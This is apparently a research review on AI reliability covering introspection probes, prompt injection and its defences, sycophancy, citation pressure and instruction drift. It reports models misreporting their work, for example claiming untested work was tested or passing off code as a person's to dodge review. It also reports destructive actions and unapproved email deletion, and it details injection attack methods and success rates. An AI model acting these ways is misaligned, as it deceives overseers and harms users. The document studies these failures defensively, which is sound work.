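In 32% of cases, the activations contained enough information for a correct judgement, but the model gave the wrong one. Datta and colleagues found the same pattern in letter counting. In 16% of cases, the model was right and the probe was wrong, so the probe was not simply a clearer readout of the model's judgement. A probe is trained on examples with known answers, so its success shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

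The gap depended on the type of puzzle. On questions about what situation would follow from an action, the probes were right 88% of the time, and in 45% of cases the probe was right while the model was wrong. Three other tasks required the model to consider many possible sequences of actions, for example to find a step that every successful plan must include. The probes were right only about 58% of the time on two of these tasks.

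Huang and colleagues use this difference to explain why prompts and scaffolding helped unevenly. In their account, both can draw out only a judgement that the model has already formed. They tried a prompt that told models to consider which situations are reachable and which steps are unavoidable. On the puzzles that needed this kind of search, it helped most of the Qwen models but made all three Gemma 4 models worse. They also built a scaffold in which the model kept files of the situations it had visited, the dead ends and the possible answers. Seven of the eight models that could use it properly did no better overall with it than with ordinary written reasoning.

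Supplying the missing information worked better. On one type of search puzzle, Qwen3.5-27B answered 56.9% of questions correctly with written reasoning and 70.0% when the researchers gave it a verified list of all reachable situations. When it had to write a program to produce the list, it scored 35.4%, mostly because its programs described the puzzle wrongly or left situations out. A false list was worse than none, lowering accuracy by about 23 points. The largest of these models has 27 billion weights, so the results may not hold for the leading models of 2026.

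### Reports about actions

People can check a model's answer to "Did you run the tests?" against a record outside the model. The scaffolding carries out every tool call, so it can log each command, its result and the files it changed. This log can't be used to check a model's claim about how it added two numbers.

The comparison is worth making because models sometimes report things they have not done, as two models did in Soni's tool-use test. OpenAI tested its leading models for such false reports in two ways. The first test uses coding tasks chosen to elicit misleading statements in a model's final message, such as false claims that it has completed an action, has access to a tool, has checked its work or is still working in the background. The second gives the model a task that would normally need a web search, but the search tool is unavailable. The model fails if its final message does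 not mention that the tool was unavailable.

At maximum reasoning effort, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading statements about its coding work 4 times as often as the newer model, Astra, and failed to mention the missing search tool 10 times as often. These ratios don't measure how common the failures are in ordinary use. A fourfold difference could mean 40% versus 10%, or 4% versus 1%. OpenAI also chose the coding tasks because they were likely to produce dishonest answers.

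Both tests ran without the standing instructions that OpenAI's own products use to discourage such statements, so the improvement must come mainly from changes in the model. Measuring what the instructions add would require a two-by-two comparison like the one OpenAI published for its confirmation policy.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two configurations of the same model, describes similar behaviour among the ways the model fell short of human researchers. In one case, the model said it had tested some work end to end when it had not. In another, it concluded from a test it never ran that it had found a security problem. It also tried to pass off its code as a person's work to avoid a second review.

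OpenAI classifies its tests of such reports under deception, while Anthropic classifies its test of honest code summaries under diligence, alongside lazy investigation and overconfidence. A false "all tests passed" could be deception or a lack of diligence. The model may misstate the record of failed tests in its context, or it may write the sentence that usually ends a coding report without checking the record. A reader can use a log to identify the false statement in both cases, but not to determine which one occurred.

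### What can stand in for introspection

Where they apply, logs are the strongest substitute for a model's own account. A program could require the model to cite a log entry for every action it says it completed, and send the report back if an entry is missing. This requires no access to the model's weights and no trust in its account. However, the log must be stored where the model can't edit it, because an agent that can edit files could otherwise change it.

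Even a complete log leaves some questions open. The same Anthropic document describes a case in which Claude reported that a new software release was healthy without enough checking. A log would show which checks Claude ran, but someone would have to decide whether they were enough. A log also can't show whether the model ignored a document it had opened, or whether a hint in the document decided its answer. Rerunning the task without the hint can help show whether the hint mattered, but this requires extra runs and leaves some uncertainty because a model's answers also vary by chance.

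Probes and related methods can detect internal states that are absent from a model's output. Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to complete a user's task, and Anthropic's analysis of its activations indicated that the model represented these actions as violations while carrying them out. But these methods require access to the model's internals, which users of most commercial models don't have. A probe also needs reliable examples to learn from. These are easy to produce for planning puzzles, because a program can check the answers, but much harder to produce for motives.

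Mythos 5's outputs repeatedly included requests that Anthropic check its self-reports against evidence of its internal states instead of taking them at face value. These requests may come from training and don't necessarily show insight, but the experiments on introspection support checking the reports. Fully checking them is not yet practical. When Anthropic published its tracing work in 2025, researchers needed a few hours to interpret the results for a prompt of only a few dozen words.

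## Planted instructions, pressure and sycophancy

People can also manipulate a model into a wrong answer or action, using the text it reads to draw it away from the instructions or evidence it should follow. Suppose an online shop's assistant answers customers and reads their emails. In prompt injection, a stranger plants instructions in one of those emails, hoping the assistant will act on them instead of the customer's request. A customer may also try to override the shop's rules, for example to get a refund the rules forbid. Or a customer may insist that a correct bill is wrong until the assistant agrees. This last failure is sycophancy, bending an answer toward what the user seems to want or believe, and it can happen without anyone intending it.

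OpenAI calls both deliberate attacks "prompt injection". It calls the injection indirect when the instructions come from third-party content and direct when the user tries to override the developer. A jailbreak, in which a user tries to get harmful help that the model was trained to refuse, is closely related to direct injection.

In all these cases the model is the target. A model that manipulates its user, for instance by building trust to change their beliefs, is a separate problem with separate tests. Anthropic studies it by having a version of Claude with reduced safety training run simulated influence campaigns.

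### Instructions and data in one stream

A model receives fetched documents in the same sequence of tokens as its instructions. Markers separate the two, but nothing in the network forces the model to treat a document only as information, and any token in the context can influence the next token it generates. Whether the model follows an instruction in a web page therefore depends on what it learned in training.

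Databases once had a similar weakness, called SQL injection. Websites inserted visitors' text directly into database commands, so a visitor could type text that changed the command. Programmers fixed this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text separately. The database interprets the command before it handles the text, so the text can't change what the command does.

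Language models have no equivalent, because a model has to interpret a document to use it. Deleting everything that looks like an instruction would not work either, because recipes and software manuals consist largely of instructions, and a user may tell an agent to do whatever Maria asks in her email. The same sentence can be legitimate or planted, depending on who wrote it and what the user authorised.

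TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 rarely succeeded, but attacks that arrived through tools and outside content succeeded more often. Such attacks can do more harm through an agent than through a chatbot, since an agent can send messages, change files and spend money.

### Warnings and filters

The simplest defence is a sentence in the system prompt that tells the model to treat fetched text as information and ignore any instructions in it. In 2024, Keegan Hines and colleagues at Microsoft went further with "spotlighting", in which software marks or re-encodes all the untrusted text so that the model can recognise it. In their experiments, this cut the success rate of attacks from over 50% to below 2%. But a warning is also just text in the context, so it works only if the model gives it more weight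 than the planted instructions.

A filter can catch a planted instruction even when the main model would follow it. Anthropic runs what it calls prompt injection probes in many of its products. They inspect each tool result before the model acts on it and flag anything that looks like a planted instruction. Claude Code's default setting, Auto mode, adds a classifier that blocks potentially dangerous tool calls, so an attack has to get past both. If each independently missed 10% of attacks, only 1% would get through, although an attack designed to look harmless might well fool both.

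Filters also raise false alarms, which can outnumber real attacks because planted instructions are rare in ordinary material. Suppose one document in 10,000 contains an attack, and a filter catches 99% of attacks but flags 1% of harmless documents. It will flag about 100 harmless documents for every real attack. A developer can reduce false alarms by making the filter less sensitive, but it will then miss more attacks.

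Early results for both kinds of defence were too optimistic. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Milad Nasr and colleagues from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere tested 12 published defences, including spotlighting and several filters, against attackers who adapted to each one. The attackers succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, but mainly against attacks that already existed.

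### Training a model to rank its instructions

Developers can also train a model to give some instructions more authority than others. In *The Instruction Hierarchy* (2024), Eric Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI ranked the developer's system prompt first, then the user's messages, then text from tools and documents. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo to follow lower-ranked instructions that were consistent with the higher-ranked ones, and to answer as if it had never seen those that conflicted. This improved the model's resistance to attacks by as much as 63% on one of their tests, and it also helped against types of attack left out of the training. As a side effect, the model refused some harmless requests.

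A fixed set of examples covers only the attacks that its makers thought of. Adversarial training instead uses an automated attacker, such as OpenAI's GPT-Red, to search for instructions that work on the model. Developers train the model to resist those instructions, and the attacker then looks for new ones. The training also has to reward the model for finishing the user's legitimate task, because otherwise the model could learn to resist attacks by ignoring documents altogether.

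Ranking and adversarial training both change the model's weights, so their protection carries over to every product that uses the model, including those whose developers add no filters. They make the model less likely to follow a planted instruction but don't guarantee that it won't, and the only way to find out how much less likely is to keep attacking it.

### Limiting what planted text can do

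Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues at Google, Google DeepMind and ETH Zurich designed CaMeL on the assumption that a model will sometimes follow planted instructions. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025) describes the system, which is pure scaffolding and works with unchanged models.

Suppose a user writes, "Find Priya's new address in my email and send her the March invoice."

1. A privileged model reads only this request. It writes a short program that searches the inbox for Priya's message, extracts an address, finds the invoice and sends it.
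2. A quarantined model reads the email and returns the address in a fixed format. It has no tools, so it can't act on anything else it finds there.
3. An interpreter runs the program. It labels every piece of data with its origin and with the people who may see it.
4. Before each action, the interpreter checks these labels against security policies written in ordinary code. A policy might allow the invoice to go to a known contact but require the user's approval for an address that came out of an email.

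A planted instruction to delete the user's files would have no effect, because the program was complete before either model read the email and doesn't include deleting files. The email could still supply a false address. Protection against that comes from the labels and the policy, and is only as good as the policy. The interpreter enforces the rules even if a model doesn't follow them, whereas OpenAI's confirmation policy depends on the agent following it.

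Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark of agent tasks such as handling email, banking and booking travel. CaMeL solved 77% of the tasks with its security guarantee in place, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence. It used nearly three times as many tokens as the undefended agent.

People have to write and maintain the policies, and a user who gets too many approval requests may start granting them unread. The design also works poorly for tasks whose steps depend on untrusted text, such as "do everything on the to-do list Sam sent me", because the privileged model has to plan before either model has read the list. It also protects actions more than answers, so a false statement planted on a web page can still end up in a summary, since no policy on tool calls would stop the quarantined model from repeating it.

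### How far GPT-6 Astra improved

OpenAI tested Astra's resistance to indirect prompt injection with automated attacks from GPT-Red. The share of attacks the model withstood rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, which cut failures by about 94%. Astra also resisted 99.99% of users' attempts to override higher-ranked instructions.

OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach in training, so the model may have become especially good at resisting that style of attack. It did less well against attacks from outside OpenAI. Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems by attacking them, runs public competitions in which people try to get agents to take harmful actions such as stealing data or moving money. OpenAI ran 1,810 attacks selected from these competitions. The estimated chance that at least one of 15 attempts would succeed in a given scenario was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

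OpenAI measured the 8.5% on a version of Astra with safeguards switched on, and OpenAI gives no figure for the model alone. So the result doesn't show how much of the improvement came from adversarial training and how much from the added software.

OpenAI also tested whether an agent would follow instructions it came across by accident. The agent had a browsing task but no internet connection, only a simulated message board whose posts encouraged it to disclose private information or approve illicit access. GPT-5.6 Sol engaged with the board in 84% of runs and followed the instructions in 52%. Astra engaged with it in 27% and never followed the instructions. OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke this behaviour, so the rates are weak evidence of how often it would happen in normal use.

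### How small rates add up

An attacker can try more than once. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of *n* attempts succeeds is:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

The table applies this to the failure rates in OpenAI's internal test.

| Failure rate per attempt | 15 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.77% (before Astra) | 43.8% | 97.9% | Almost 100% |
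| 0.21% (Astra) | 3.1% | 19.0% | 87.8% |

Astra's lower rate protects well against an attacker who gets 15 tries, but much less against one who gets a thousand. The attacker can also spread those tries across many people. As Anthropic points out, the same email can go to a thousand inboxes. If an agent reads each of those inboxes, an attack that works 0.1% of the time will succeed once on average.

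Real attempts are not independent, because some scenarios are easy to attack and others resist almost everything. VentureBeat reports figures from a system card that Anthropic published in February 2026. In one setting without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. If attempts were independent, at least one in 200 would almost certainly have succeeded, but the actual rate was 78.6%, or 57.1% with safeguards. The formula therefore overestimates the success rate when scenarios differ this much, though without safeguards the rate over 200 attempts was still more than four times the rate for a single attempt.

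The same reasoning, in reverse, gives a per-attempt rate for the Gray Swan results. If attempts were independent and all scenarios equally hard, Astra's 8.5% within 15 attempts would correspond to about 0.6% per attempt, and GPT-5.6 Sol's 27.0% to about 2.1%.

### Claude with and without probes

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 has results from nearly the same benchmark, with 1,804 attacks in 37 scenarios. Fable 5.1 is one version behind Fable 5.2, which *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced on 9 November. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.1% of the time on one attempt, 0.7% within 10 attempts and 1.0% within 15. For Claude Opus 5, the figures were 0.4%, 3.6% and 4.8%. The tests used Anthropic's ordinary blocking classifiers but not the prompt injection probes.

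Fable 5.1's 1.0% is not directly comparable with Astra's 8.5%, because the sets of attacks and the safeguards differed. Models also tend to do worse on attacks that competition entrants wrote for them, and Anthropic reports only on models that were not targets in the competitions, so a new model can score well partly because nobody has yet tailored attacks to it. Most of the attacks that beat Fable 5.1 involved operating a computer through its screen, where 4.1% succeeded within 15 attempts, compared with 0.3% in coding and none in other uses of tools.

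Anthropic warns that testing against a fixed set of known attacks can give false reassurance, and its own coding tests show how much. They used Shade, an automated attacker that Gray Swan trained against earlier Claude models in 40 scenarios. Gray Swan then ran Shade against newer models in the same scenarios, with 200 attempts per scenario. Gray Swan later built a stronger version, trained for longer on a wider range of attacks. For models with reasoning switched on, the table gives the share of attempts that succeeded, then the number of scenarios in which at least one did.

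| Successful attacks in coding | Attempts, no probes | Attempts, with probes | Scenarios, no probes | Scenarios, with probes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1, earlier attacker | 9.26% | 2.05% | 31 of 40 | 18 of 40 |
| Fable 5.1, stronger attacker | 56.87% | 12.80% | 38 of 40 | 36 of 40 |
| Opus 5, earlier attacker | 2.68% | 0.39% | 27 of 40 | 11 of 40 |
| Opus 5, stronger attacker | 90.93% | 18.21% | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 |
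| Sonnet 5, earlier attacker | 0.30% | 0.09% | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 |
| Sonnet 5, stronger attacker | 19.47% | 15.76% | 36 of 40 | 35 of 40 |

Against the stronger attacker, the probes stopped 77% of the attempts that would have worked on Fable 5.1, but made only two more scenarios safe. With 200 tries, the attacker nearly always found one that got through. Even the earlier attacker, which succeeded in only 0.39% of its attempts against Opus 5, succeeded at least once in 11 of 40 scenarios.

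Anthropic calls this a deliberately permissive test. Real attackers rarely know the exact setting in advance, and repeating an attack makes it more likely that someone will notice. The high rates are therefore more useful for comparing defences than for estimating everyday risk.

How much the probes helped also depended on the model. They removed 80% of the stronger attacker's successes against Opus 5 but only 19% of those against Sonnet 5, which was much harder to fool even without them. This may be because the probes catch the obvious attacks, which Sonnet 5 already resisted. OpenAI's confirmation policy and Auto-review also did less for Astra than for GPT-5.6 Sol.

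One of Anthropic's safeguards made injection easier. Fable 5.1 has a classifier that detects possible misuse in cyberattacks and sends suspicious requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. In the coding tests, it rerouted 95% of requests with the earlier attacker and about 64% with the stronger one. In both tests without probes, every successful attack was against Opus 4.8, and none succeeded on the requests Fable 5.1 answered itself (369 in one test and 2,826 in the other).

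The requests that stayed with Fable 5.1 may have contained weaker attacks, so these zeros don't prove that the new model would have resisted every attack. But they mean that the 9.26% and 56.87% mostly measure a system that swapped its model partway through. The classifier reduced one risk and increased another, and Anthropic says it is working on how its classifiers interact.

### Whether anyone can solve prompt injection

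In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre argued in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* that developers may never fully eliminate prompt injection, because language models have no equivalent of SQL's parameterised queries. It advised developers to limit what an attacked system can do, and to avoid using language models where they cannot tolerate the remaining risk. OpenAI also conceded that month that prompt injection, like scams, is unlikely to disappear completely.

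The progress since then is real, but it doesn't contradict the agency's argument, which was about guarantees. A fall from 3.77% to 0.21% makes attacks harder and protects many users from crude ones. But a parameterised query keeps working however clever the attacker is, whereas the failure rate of the same Opus 5 model rose from 2.68% to 90.93% when Gray Swan improved the attacker.

Companies let people handle money even though people fall for fraudulent emails, but they use spending limits, second signatures and audits, which is close to the agency's advice. CaMeL applies the same thinking in software. It offers the kind of guarantee that training has not, but only for actions its policies cover, and it makes the agent somewhat less useful. A low failure rate may be enough for an agent that only reads public web pages and has no private data. But if an agent can read a company's files and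 also send email, limiting what it can send matters more than lowering the failure rate further.

### The GPT-4o rollback

Unlike prompt injection, sycophancy doesn't require an attacker, because ordinary training to please people can produce it. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon posted conversations in which the model praised plainly bad business ideas and supported a decision to stop taking medication. OpenAI changed the system prompt on 27 April to reduce the flattery and began restoring the previous version of the model the next day.

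OpenAI traced the problem to several changes in training that had each looked beneficial. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to approve of answers that agree with them, and OpenAI concluded that the new reward had weakened the main one, which had been limiting sycophancy. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also seemed to make the sycophancy worse in some cases.

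The update did well in OpenAI's automated evaluations, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. A trial that measures what users like can't easily detect sycophancy, because sycophantic answers tend to please users.

Researchers already knew that approval and sycophancy were connected. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues, mostly at Anthropic, found that agreement with the user's views was one of the best predictors of which answer people would prefer. When they asked models to reconsider correct answers, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of the questions.

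### What prompts and later training achieved

OpenAI's quickest remedy in April 2025 was to change the system prompt. The company said the change removed much of the harm but published no figures, and it still replaced the model within days.

Changing the prompt can lead models to use knowledge they already have to refuse a mistaken request. Shan Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When helpfulness backfires*, asked models to write messages telling people to take one drug instead of another, when the two were the brand name and generic name of the same drug. The models could match the names, so a good answer would have pointed out the mistake. GPT-4, GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini complied every time. When the prompt said that the model could refuse and told it to recall the relevant facts first, GPT-4 and GPT-4o refused 94% of the requests.

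Training achieved slightly more, without a reminder. After fine-tuning on examples of such requests, two smaller models refused 99% to 100% of new ones about other drugs, and their scores on general tests stayed about the same. However, these requests were based on an obvious factual error. The right answer is much harder to determine when someone asks whether a poem is good or a sister is being unfair.

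*Ask don't tell* (2026), a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, reported that models were more sycophantic when users stated an opinion than when they asked a question, and that sycophancy increased with how certain the user sounded. Telling a model to turn the user's statement into a question before answering worked better than telling it not to be sycophantic. Software could do this rewording automatically, removing some of the pressure from the text before the model answers it.

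To train GPT-5, released in August 2025, OpenAI scored replies for sycophancy and used the scores as a reward. On a fixed set of conversations likely to provoke sycophancy, the score fell from 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o to 0.052 for GPT-5's standard model and 0.040 for its reasoning model. In early measurements in ChatGPT, sycophantic replies fell by 69% for free users and 75% for paying users. GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways, so the reward may not account for all of the drop.

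Some users disliked the result because they found GPT-5 cold. Within about a week, OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying customers and made GPT-5 warmer. It said its tests showed no increase in sycophancy from the added warmth. A developer can therefore separate warmth from agreement to some extent, but the commercial pressure that produced the April update remains.

### Citations as pressure

A claim that appears to have authority behind it can also put pressure on a model. This matters for search tools, which fill the context with sources. Khurana, Ramana RN and Kumar (2026), in *Authority, Truth, and Citation Bias*, tested whether a citation alone changes how a model treats a claim. They presented 110,282 true and false claims from general knowledge, science, law and medicine, each with a real or invented citation, and also without any citation for comparison. The citations gave only an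 author, a publication and a year.

The seven models tested included Llama 3.1 8B, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT 5.4 mini, but none of their developers' leading models. Another model, Qwen3-8B, was given the correct label and judged whether each response was wrong.

Citations raised the overall error rate in every model, with a larger effect on true claims than on false ones. Attaching an invented citation to true claims raised the error rate on them by 22 percentage points for Llama 3.1 8B, 20 for GPT 5.4 mini and 15 for Claude Haiku 4.5. The smallest increase was about 3 points, for DeepSeek V3.2. Real citations also raised errors on true claims in six of the seven models, by up to 16 points.

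On false claims, invented citations made Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 4 31B and Phi-4 Mini more likely to make an error, by at most 4.6 points. They made Llama, Claude and GPT 5.4 mini less likely to make an error, by 6.5 to 13.9 points, and had almost no effect on DeepSeek.

Khurana and colleagues describe the result as a failure of reasoning under pressure from authority. For the three models that improved on false claims, a simpler explanation is that a citation made them more likely to reject any claim, which would lower their accuracy on true claims and raise it on false ones. The prestige of the publication made almost no difference, which is also hard to explain as deference to authority.

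The models had good reason to distrust many of the citations. Half of the invented ones came from a different field than the claim. The real citations for general knowledge were also mismatched, because Khurana and colleagues had no proper sources for those claims and borrowed details from papers in the other three fields. Invented citations caused the most errors on true claims in general knowledge, where error rates were 35% to 77%.

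Khurana and colleagues also state that true claims with invented citations produced the most errors in every model, but their error rates contradict this for two models. Gemma 3 4B was wrong on 24% of those claims and on 42% of false claims with no citation. For DeepSeek V3.2, the rates were 16% and 19%.

The experiment doesn't establish their conclusion that citations make retrieval systems less accurate on facts the model would otherwise get right, because a retrieval system normally supplies the passage as well as the reference, and the model can check the claim against it. The results apply more directly when a user pastes in a claim with only a reference. Opening with "According to" and the source was one of the two riskiest citation formats for five of the seven models, while giving only an author and a year was the safest for six.

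## Losing track of instructions over long conversations and tasks

Models also stop following instructions when nobody is attacking them or pressing them to agree. In instruction drift, a model follows an instruction at first, then follows it less and less as the conversation or task grows longer, even though the instruction stays in the context window. Drift differs from running out of context, where the software has removed the instruction, so the model can't see it. It also differs from misreading an instruction, which would make the model break it from the first reply. A change of persona is broader than drifting from one instruction, because the model stops behaving like the helpful assistant that post-training made it, even if nobody gave it instructions about its character.

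Suppose a novelist gives an assistant three instructions: reply in at most three bullet points, act as a sceptical editor, and suggest changes without editing the file. At the fourth exchange, the novelist asks for a full explanation of one comment and gets five paragraphs. The assistant then answers every later question at that length, even simple ones, and never goes back to bullet points. Over the next dozen exchanges, the novelist explains how much the book means to them, and the assistant's criticism gradually turns into praise. By the thirtieth exchange the context window is nearly full, so the software replaces the conversation with a summary, which describes the task as "improving chapter three" and omits the instruction not to edit the file. When the novelist types "carry on", the assistant rewrites the file.

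The rules about bullet points and scepticism were still in the context when the assistant stopped following them, so those failures are drift. The summary had left out the ban on editing. *Governance Decay* (2026) makes the same distinction between rules that lose their effect in a long context and rules that a summary omits. A model can also drift from a rule it still recalls. *Models Recall What They Violate* (2026) asks models to restate their rules at the end of a conversation, and counts the cases where a model restates them accurately despite having broken one.

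### Two chatbots in conversation

*Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2024) measured drift by having two copies of a chatbot talk to each other for eight rounds. Each copy had its own system prompt, drawn from a set of 100, such as an instruction to reply in French or to be joyful. At each round, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what a tourist does in London, and a program scored how well the answer followed the prompt. Across 200 conversations, LLaMA2-chat-70B gradually stopped following its own prompt and began to follow its partner's. The model dates from 2023, so the size of the effect is only of historical interest, but later papers still discuss the proposed cause.

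One cause is attention, the mechanism by which a model weighs earlier tokens when it chooses the next one. The weights in each attention head add up to 1, so more text leaves less for the system prompt. Kenneth Li and colleagues measured the system prompt's share of attention in a smaller LLaMA2 model. It stayed roughly level while the model wrote a reply, then dropped sharply at the next turn. The share would have declined smoothly if attention had spread evenly over the longer text, so the conversation partner's messages seem to matter as well as the length.

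The researchers then increased the prompt's share of attention from π to π^k, with k between 0 and 1. With k = 0.5, a share of 10% becomes about 32%. The model followed its prompt better, which supports the idea that too little attention to the prompt is one cause of drift, but larger increases lowered its score on a test of general knowledge. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) reviews other possible causes, including a return to the model's default style and sycophancy towards the other speaker.

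### Tasks that arrive in pieces

People often explain what they want over several messages. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split complete instructions into pieces to test how much this lowers models' performance. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. He gains 12 an hour, so he needs five hours. If the user gives only the rate and the target at first, a model may answer three hours. When the user later mentions the melting, the model should revise that answer, but it may build on it instead.

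The researchers used 600 instructions for six kinds of task, including code, database queries, mathematics and summaries. They ran 15 models ten times on each instruction in each condition, with GPT-4o-mini simulating the user. Scores were on average 39% lower when the instruction arrived in pieces than when it came in one message. Listing all the pieces in a single message preserved 95.1% of the original performance, so the rewording introduced by splitting the instructions explains little of the loss.

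The models mainly became less reliable. Their scores in their best runs fell by 16%, while the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled. They could often do the task, but an early mistake tended to ruin the result. Laban and colleagues found that the models answered too soon, relied heavily on those answers, neglected the middle turns, and wrote long replies that added their own assumptions. Reasoning models did no better. Their replies were about a third longer, which left more room for such assumptions. This test measures a wider problem than instruction drift, since some instructions arrive late, but it also shows how a model's early output can outweigh what the user says.

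Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *What if LLMs Ate Their Words*, directly tested how a model's earlier replies affect its last one. They took finished conversations, replaced every reply except the last with the word "Acknowledged", and had the model write the last reply again. On tasks with a right or wrong result, this fixed 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures. On a smaller set of conversations, repeating the word to match the original length made almost no difference, so the gain did not come from a shorter context.

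Some of these reversals are probably due to chance. When the researchers ran the most influential change to a single reply three times in each of 60 conversations, only 43 conversations gave the same kind of result every time. Removing the model's earlier replies raised scores by 22 points out of 100 on tasks that required calls to other software but lowered them by 13 on coding tasks, perhaps because a half-finished program is useful to the model that has to complete it. So a model's earlier replies can mislead it, much as wrong citations reappeared later in HalluHard's conversations, but deleting all its earlier replies is a poor general remedy.

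### How newer models do

The loss was only slightly smaller when Laban's team repeated the test on newer models, falling from 39% to 33%, according to The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy*. On Python tasks, some models lost only 10% to 20%.

Jinnan Li and colleagues also compared newer and older models on the same tasks. Splitting the instructions over a conversation lowered GPT-5.6 Luna's score by 13.7 points out of 100 and Grok 4.5's by 16.4, compared with 19.3 for the older GPT-4o. The two open models' scores fell further, by 21.1 points for DeepSeek V3.2 and 22.4 for Qwen3-14B. Grok scored higher than the other models when given the whole instruction at once, but Luna's score fell the least when the instructions were split. The test did not include Claude Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra.

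Adding search does not remove the problem. In *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, Handa and Azad (2026) simulated 1.5 million conversations in which ten models answered questions that needed several facts, usually using one of seven retrieval systems. Revealing the question in pieces lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average, even when the software searched with all the user's messages so far. Gemma-4-31B lost 0.7 points out of 100, while GPT-5.6 Luna, the best model overall, lost 5.4.

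Some of that loss came from rewording the question as a list of clues. With four of the seven retrieval systems, the rewording alone lowered scores more than the whole conversation did, because the search no longer found the right passages. Spreading the clues over several turns recovered some of the loss by giving the software more chances to search. But when the search had found all the needed passages for both versions of a question, the conversational version still scored 11.6 points lower because the model failed to put the evidence together.

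*SEQUOR* (2026) comes closer to testing instruction drift in the strict sense. Its 1,400 conversations run for 50 turns each, and some add or replace rules along the way. Current models followed the rules less well as turns and rules accumulated. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) found that over eight turns of changing requirements, models broke previously correct behaviour in 40% to 73% of tasks, depending on the model. Later turns rarely restored it. The models included GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, so newer ones may do better.

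Drift may also level off. *Drift No More?* (2025) measured how far models' output diverged from a reference in rewriting tasks and simulated customer service, and found that the divergence settled at a stable level. This is compatible with SEQUOR's results, because divergence can be stable while a model still breaks many of its rules.

### Goals and personas

An agent can lose track of its goal as well as its rules. In *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Arike, Donoway and colleagues gave agents a goal in a simulated trading job and then exposed them to competing goals. The best agent, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens in the hardest setting, but every model drifted to some degree. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) reports that newer models resist this pressure better, though they can pick up a weaker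 agent's drift when they continue from its record. The amount of drift also varied inconsistently between versions of the prompt.

*The Assistant Axis* (2026), Anthropic's work on persona drift by Lu and colleagues, examines a model's activations instead of its compliance with a rule. The researchers found a direction in these activations that indicates how closely the model is behaving like its usual assistant self, and they used it to track when the model moved away from that character during a conversation. According to *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026), this drift occurred particularly in conversations about the model's own nature and in conversations with vulnerable users.

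In some case studies, the user caused the change with a single jailbreak or by escalating slowly. In others, the subject of the conversation drew the model away from its usual character without anyone intending it. Models that had drifted reinforced delusions, supported users' isolation and encouraged suicidal thoughts. When the researchers replayed the same user messages while limiting the activations along this direction, the replies were less harmful. A person or another model played the user in these cases, so they show what can happen but not how often. Limiting the activations leaves the weights unchanged but, like a probe, requires access to the model's internals.

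### Repeating the instructions

The simplest scaffolding remedy is to repeat the instructions to the model. Laban and colleagues tested two versions of this on four kinds of task. One added a final message that repeated everything the user had said, and the other repeated all the user's earlier messages at every turn.

| Average score | One message | In pieces | In pieces, repeated at the end | In pieces, repeated every turn |
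|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 66.5 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 76.6 | 65.3 |

Repeating everything the user had said at the end of the conversation recovered about half of the loss, but real software has no way to predict which message will be the last. Repeating it at every turn recovered 31% of the loss for GPT-4o-mini and 18% for GPT-4o. Repetition left the model's earlier wrong answers in the context. In Handa and Azad's test, repetition could close the whole gap when the retrieval system first extracted names or keywords from the question, but only part of it for other retrieval systems.

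The effect of reminders also fades. In *SEQUOR*, resetting the rules partway through a conversation brought models back to their initial performance, which then declined faster than before. Repeating the rules more often uses more of the context window, and another copy may not help much if a model can already restate the rule it is breaking.

### Summaries that lose the rules

When a long task fills the context window, compaction replaces the old text with a summary. This frees space for more work. The summary usually preserves the goal and the current state of the task, but it is much less likely to preserve rules about how to do the work.

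In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) asked an agent running on OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion but not to act until told. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction, which summarized the conversation at 100,000 tokens. The user then sent a message such as "continue", and the agent deleted emails without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had omitted the rule in 28 of those sessions, out of 75 where it did so overall. In the 25 sessions where the summary kept the rule, the agent deleted emails in only 2. When the user restated the rule right after compaction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions.

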